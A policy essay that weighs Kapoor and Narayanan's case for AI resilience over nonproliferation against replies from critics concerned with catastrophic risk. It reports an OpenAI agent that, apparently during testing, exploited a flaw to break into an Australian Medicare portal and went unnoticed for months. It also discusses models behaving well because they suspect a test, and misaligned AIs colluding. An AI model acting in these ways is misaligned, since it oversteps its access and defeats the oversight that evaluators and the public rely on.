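Kapoor and Narayanan also don't estimate how many orders suppliers screen or how many dangerous ones they catch. Coverage matters because an attacker can look for the one supplier that does not check. Their call for better screening implies that the present system has gaps, but whether screening can serve as a main barrier depends on how large those gaps are. A mistake can also be harder to recover from than most cyberattacks. An organization can often restore its computers after a break-in, but a single successful release of a contagious pathogen could kill people far from where it began.

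### Restriction as one layer

Since no single defense is perfect, Kapoor and Narayanan want several, which raises the question of whether an access limit could be one of them. In an example with invented numbers, attackers make 1,000 attempts against three defenses, each of which misses 40 percent of attacks. If the defenses fail independently, 6.4 percent of the attempts (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or 64, get past all three. An access limit that halved the number of attempts would reduce that to 32, as long as the defenses' miss rates stayed the same.

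| Invented case | Attempts | Share that succeeds | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limit alone | 500 | 100% | 500 |
| Three independent defenses | 1,000 | 6.4% | 64 |
| Three independent defenses and the access limit | 500 | 6.4% | 32 |
| Three defenses that always fail together | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Three defenses that always fail together and the access limit | 500 | 40% | 200 |

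The three defenses do far better than the access limit alone, which supports the warning against relying on a single barrier. But the limit still halves the number of successful attempts when the other defenses are in place, so the argument for layering gives no reason to leave access restrictions out.

Assuming that the defenses fail independently is generous, because the same new technique might deceive an email filter, a browser and an employee. Three defenses that always fail together are no better than one. If one attack in ten defeats every defense, while each defense still misses 40 percent overall and the failures are otherwise independent, about 13 percent of attacks succeed. That is roughly double the share under full independence. The more often the defenses fail together, the more attacks an access limit prevents, provided that it does not fail for the same reason.

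Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that the limit may not halve successful attacks, because it might mainly discourage casual attackers, whom the other defenses would have stopped anyway. It could also weaken those defenses by taking AI tools away from defenders, as happened when Anthropic shut off both its models in June. In the illustration, the limit's benefit disappears if each defense's miss rate rises from 40 percent to just over 50 percent. Exempting defenders from the limit, as Project Glasswing tries to do, avoids some of this loss, but only for the defenders who are included.

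### Who would build the defenses

Resilience depends on legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for managing these well, and they blame veto points and procedures that have accumulated over decades. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the AI debate support.

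The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since made some progress. On June 10 it ordered federal agencies to rank flaws by practical danger, based on factors such as whether the affected system is reachable from the internet and whether attackers can automate the attack. In the worst cases, agencies must repair the flaw within three days and check whether an intruder has already got in. This is the kind of downstream defense that Kapoor and Narayanan want, but the order does not bind hospitals, schools or local governments, or fund their repairs.

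Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer to improve ordinary policymaking, and they warn that a government that fails to do so may be forced into more burdensome and less effective restrictions. Their alternative to nonproliferation therefore depends on many public bodies becoming competent at work that, by their account, the US government has so far mostly failed to do.

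## How critics concerned with catastrophic risk have answered

Most critics who fear an AI catastrophe also want better downstream defenses, but they doubt that governments can build these defenses in time, or that the defenses would stop a misaligned system, one that acts against the intent of its developer or user. The journalist Derek Thompson, the AI Futures Project and the writer Olivia Helens replied to Kapoor and Narayanan directly. The other authors discussed here either argue for restriction independently or study how long it could last.

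### Restriction as a way to gain time

Not every supporter of restriction wants to keep a capability from everyone permanently. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes nonproliferation only for terrorist groups and small pariah states. It assumes that rival superpowers will both have powerful AI and will deter each other by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper came out a month before Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay, so it is not a reply.

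Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and the computing power that goes into a model correlates at over 95 percent with its benchmark performance. A seller would need a license naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check data centers against declared inventories, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. A chip can also estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by timing signals from several landmarks, and it could shut itself down in the wrong country. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect some smuggling anyway and only hope to reduce it. They also want AI companies to protect model weights from terrorists and disloyal insiders, but think that keeping out the best state spies could take years and would drive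 away foreign researchers.

This answers part of the objection that containment needs unprecedented international agreement. Washington cooperated with Moscow and Beijing on weapons of mass destruction out of self-preservation, and a superpower has little reason to want terrorists to have dangerous AI. But chip controls do much less to contain models that are already public, because running a downloaded model takes far less computing power than training it did. A small group may therefore not need many chips. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that publishing weights capable of helping someone build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing those weights to a rival superpower. Their plan therefore seems to need limits on the most dangerous open-weight releases, and Kapoor and Narayanan oppose such limits. It would also need China's help, since Chinese companies publish the leading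 open models.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not appear to have answered the paper directly. They argue more generally that AI has no bottleneck like uranium and that adversaries, "especially nation-states", can match the most advanced AI within months. This objection is stronger against a plan to contain China than against one to contain terrorists.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the research organization RAND, models how long such controls could last. In the model, each actor compares what an AI capability is worth to it with what the capability costs to acquire. As costs fall, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and the gap widens between the number who want it and the number the authorities will tolerate. Enforcement can eventually require more work than the authorities can sustain, even if they never relax the rules.

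A control that raises costs gains only limited time. For example, if the cost of reproducing a capability halved every year, a control that doubled the cost would delay a given attacker by one year, and one that quadrupled it would delay them by two. Sytsma thinks governments can lengthen the delay by choosing enforcement methods that stay cheap as the number of actors to monitor grows. He would use the time to build downstream safeguards, especially control of the scarce inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm. Kapoor agrees almost completely about how to use the time. He and Narayanan wrote in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that if restriction can gain only a few months, resilience becomes the urgent priority. They differ from Sytsma mainly on whether those months justify the drawbacks of restriction.

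*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models that question mathematically. In its simplest version, adversaries who catch up at speed λ still do a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the harm they would have done with immediate access, where ρ is the rate at which the model discounts later harm. Suppose ρ is 5 percent a year. If adversaries lag by six months on average, λ is 2 and restriction prevents only about 2 percent of the harm. If they lag by ten years, it prevents a third. Restriction also keeps the capability from some defenders, so there can be a catch-up speed above which broad release is better than control. Testers in 2026 measured lags of four to eight months, which are much closer to the six-month case. But this version treats harm as a steady flow and doesn't include the extra benefit of defenders repairing flaws before attackers gain the capability, which is the main reason for wanting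 a delay.

### Whether society can adapt fast enough

Thompson, who accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's economic view, asks what happens if they are wrong about the rest. He cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, that AI has a 60 percent chance of reaching recursive self-improvement by 2028. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he also argues that older technologies are a poor guide to AI because its dangerous abilities emerge without even its developers foreseeing them. They quote a sentence of his to show that he supports extraordinary restrictions, but it is more tentative than they suggest. Thompson writes that he can understand such restrictions, and can also understand treating AI as normal and letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. Kapoor and Narayanan infer his support from his conclusion that AI is abnormal, and acknowledge that he proposes no particular restriction.

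They reply that earlier technologies brought unfamiliar dangers too. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. This is a good example of lawmakers shifting from restricting information to punishing wrongdoers, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar dangers, because bomb recipes did not gain new abilities every few months as AI models do.

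The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, goes much further than Thompson. Its 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become capable enough to make most of Kapoor and Narayanan's reassurances irrelevant. The reply also disputes their evidence for slow adoption. They had pointed to hospitals, where software for predicting sepsis spread slowly and worked badly. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to approve it. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that the ones who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Kapoor and Narayanan leave military AI out of their analysis.

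Narayanan and Kapoor answered the point about self-improvement, at least in outline, in their September 2025 guide. They say that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a system that needs data from hospital trials still has to wait for the trials. They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They accept a more definite test in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025. If, within a decade, companies develop and deploy AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

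On nonproliferation itself, the AI Futures Project finds it surprising that spreading AI beyond anyone's control would help policymakers respond to shocks. It asks whether a government could more easily tighten sanctions on terrorists with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The banks would clearly be easier, but Kapoor and Narayanan use "resilience" to mean society's ability to withstand a shock, not a government's ability to issue an order quickly. A system with thousands of parts may survive the loss of any one of them.

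The reply's other complaint, which is more damaging, is that hardly anyone in AI safety wants to ban open models while leaving big companies alone. The reply predicts that corporate AI will become dangerous long before open-source AI does, so it favors regulating the companies and seeking treaties between countries. Such rules could reduce the concentration of power as well as the risk of losing control. If so, the policymaker's dilemma is less severe than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. They do not appear to have replied to this point specifically, though their objection about international coordination still applies to the treaties.

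Olivia Helens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, rejects Kapoor and Narayanan's premise that AI is a normal technology but accepts much of their policy. She attributes slow adoption to institutions and argues that a transformation can be slow and still be unprecedented. She thinks their policy conclusions may be correct because a world with such a technology cannot safely slow its defenses while adversaries improve their attacks. She leaves decentralization to a separate debate. Her position suggests that the case for resilience doesn't depend on AI being normal. The case against restriction depends on it more, since Kapoor and Narayanan concede that nonproliferation is appealing if superintelligence is coming. They do not appear to have answered her.

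Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, independently argues for stronger rules. In a 2026 essay, he writes that transparency laws and chip export controls "are not enough", and that Mythos Preview proved that AI models are strategically important tools. Anthropic might well gain from rules that only rich developers can meet, which was Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about licensing in 2023. That is a reason to examine his proposals carefully, but he could still be right about the danger.

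### Whether downstream defenses would stop a misaligned system

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They expect ordinary caution to catch a dangerous system early. If a robot ignored traffic laws or stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them from a store as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. A deceptive system is harder to catch because it might behave well until it had gained power. They call this "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for deception, and downstream defenses remain if both methods fail.

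The AI Futures Project replies with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you if the Mossad wants your data. Intelligence agencies therefore don't rely on computer security alone, and also try to ensure that their own agents are loyal. The AI Futures Project wants alignment to get the same priority. It thinks controls on AI are valuable while systems are near human level, partly because they gain time, but will fail against much more capable systems. It also thinks defensive AI might not help, because the attacker's and defender's systems could strike a deal if both are misaligned. Kapoor and Narayanan do not appear to have answered this last point, which is a serious one for anybody who wants to use AI to defend against other AI systems.

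An incident in Australia tests the claim about early failure. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and reached both public and non-public files. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent had found that it could send instructions through a public reporting page, without a password, and the server would run them. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may also have been affected. OpenAI noticed only in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack unacceptable and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed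 by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument assumes that a system proves reliable in settings where mistakes do little harm before it gets access to anything important. This agent seems to have been in training or testing, yet it reached a government server, and its developer took about two months to notice. So a system can fail an early test without anyone promptly finding out, and the test can do harm outside the laboratory.

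The breach is not evidence of a coming catastrophe. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent was hiding a long-term plan, and it used an ordinary software flaw that a human intruder could also have used and a patch would have fixed. That supports spending on downstream defense. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI would surely be one of them. A license could have required better isolation during testing, but so could a safety rule that did not limit the number of developers. Kapoor and Narayanan do not appear to have written about the incident.

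Deception poses a different problem because a good test result may not predict a model's behavior outside the test. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the 2025 essay that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. Suppose a model misbehaves in a test, and its developer repeats the test with a newer model. The newer model misbehaves less often, but its output more often includes statements that it may be in a test.

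The improvement may mean that the newer model is safer or that it is better at recognizing a test and behaving accordingly, and the results alone can't distinguish these explanations. A model can suspect a test without deceiving the tester, and one that always suspects a test might always behave well. But if a model behaves well because it suspects a test, passing many low-stakes tests is weak evidence of how it will behave when the stakes are real.

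By November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan had accepted much of this. In the joint essay in Asterisk, they wrote that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that evaluations do not detect. They advised people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and not to give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe. This fits their older preference for limiting what AI may access, but it is hard to reconcile with the confidence they showed in the paperclip example. Their co-authors from *AI 2027* signed the same advice but expect it to stop working once systems become superhuman.

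### Small chances of irreversible disaster

Some critics would restrict AI even if they thought a catastrophe unlikely. They multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, add up the results for each policy, and choose the policy with the highest total. Suppose a restriction lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation, before counting future generations. Helens reasons this way when she argues that the possible impact is large enough to outweigh a low probability. She thinks biological weapons are the most concrete case, because AI would only have to make them easier for people to build, and one success might be enough.

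Kapoor and Narayanan object that nobody has good grounds for the probability used in this calculation. If the same restriction reduces the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If it raises the chance by the same amount, for instance by drawing effort away from downstream defenses, the expected result is 8,000 more deaths. They stress this uncertainty about whether restriction lowers or raises the risk, and add that there is no agreed way to count a loss of liberty or the value of people who do not yet exist.

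Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish uncertainty that research can resolve from uncertainty about events that have not yet unfolded. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but its course was already set, and further measurements resolved the matter. A 10 percent forecast of nuclear war mostly reflects the second kind of uncertainty. They call a risk speculative if, as with the asteroid, the true risk may be zero and research might show it, and they put catastrophic misalignment in that category.

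The AI Futures Project thinks the distinction does not hold. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. Facts that nobody yet knows could settle that question as well. The AI Futures Project also accuses Kapoor and Narayanan of a double standard, because they want governments to worry about AI eroding social trust but have no precise model of how that might happen. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that there are many precedents for new technology disrupting society and none for an AI takeover. That justifies more confidence about the risk of social disruption, but it doesn't justify ignoring a possible takeover.

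The reply's best example is COVID-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a split between people who extrapolated the growth in cases and people who trusted that the world rarely changes so fast. The second group was relying on a reasonable habit, but it was wrong. Declining to act was also a bet, and the AI Futures Project accuses Kapoor and Narayanan of making the same one by treating deep uncertainty as proof of safety. This is unfair, since they want governments to prepare for catastrophes through resilience. But their advice to support open models, though cautious, does depend on a judgment that superintelligence is not close, so they are estimating that risk even though they decline to put a number on it.

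Irreversibility gives the critics a stronger argument than any particular probability estimate. A government can lift a restriction later, but nobody can take back a published model, so waiting has some value while evidence is still coming in. Kapoor and Narayanan ask policymakers to be ready to change course, and releasing models openly is the one part of their program where that may be impossible. They would answer that emergency powers also tend to become permanent. Waiting also preserves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model a few months later. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, control is the better policy if the penalty for irreversibility is large enough, however fast adversaries catch up, but release can be better even when adversaries are slow if the benefits of access are large enough. Neither quantity has an agreed value, so the choice still depends on estimates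 whose grounding is disputed.

### Policies that both sides accept

The joint essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Kapoor and others looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought Kapoor and Narayanan together with three people who wrote *AI 2027*, and he wrote the first draft. All of them want developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to evaluate systems during and after training. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbors for outside researchers. They agree that nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers. Their shared proposals include neither licenses for developers nor a ban on open-weight models.

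Both sides also support early warning. Kapoor and Narayanan included it in their 2025 program, and the joint essay recommends that governments build enough expertise to track AI and watch for companies whose systems are improving rapidly in secret. The AI Futures Project describes the pair as "maybe 75% allies", and its reply endorses mandatory incident reporting, which they also want.

The Medicare breach shows why such a rule would matter. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, weeks after finding the intrusion, and did so by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency responsible, read the email the next day but didn't alert the country's cyber defense agency until September 15.
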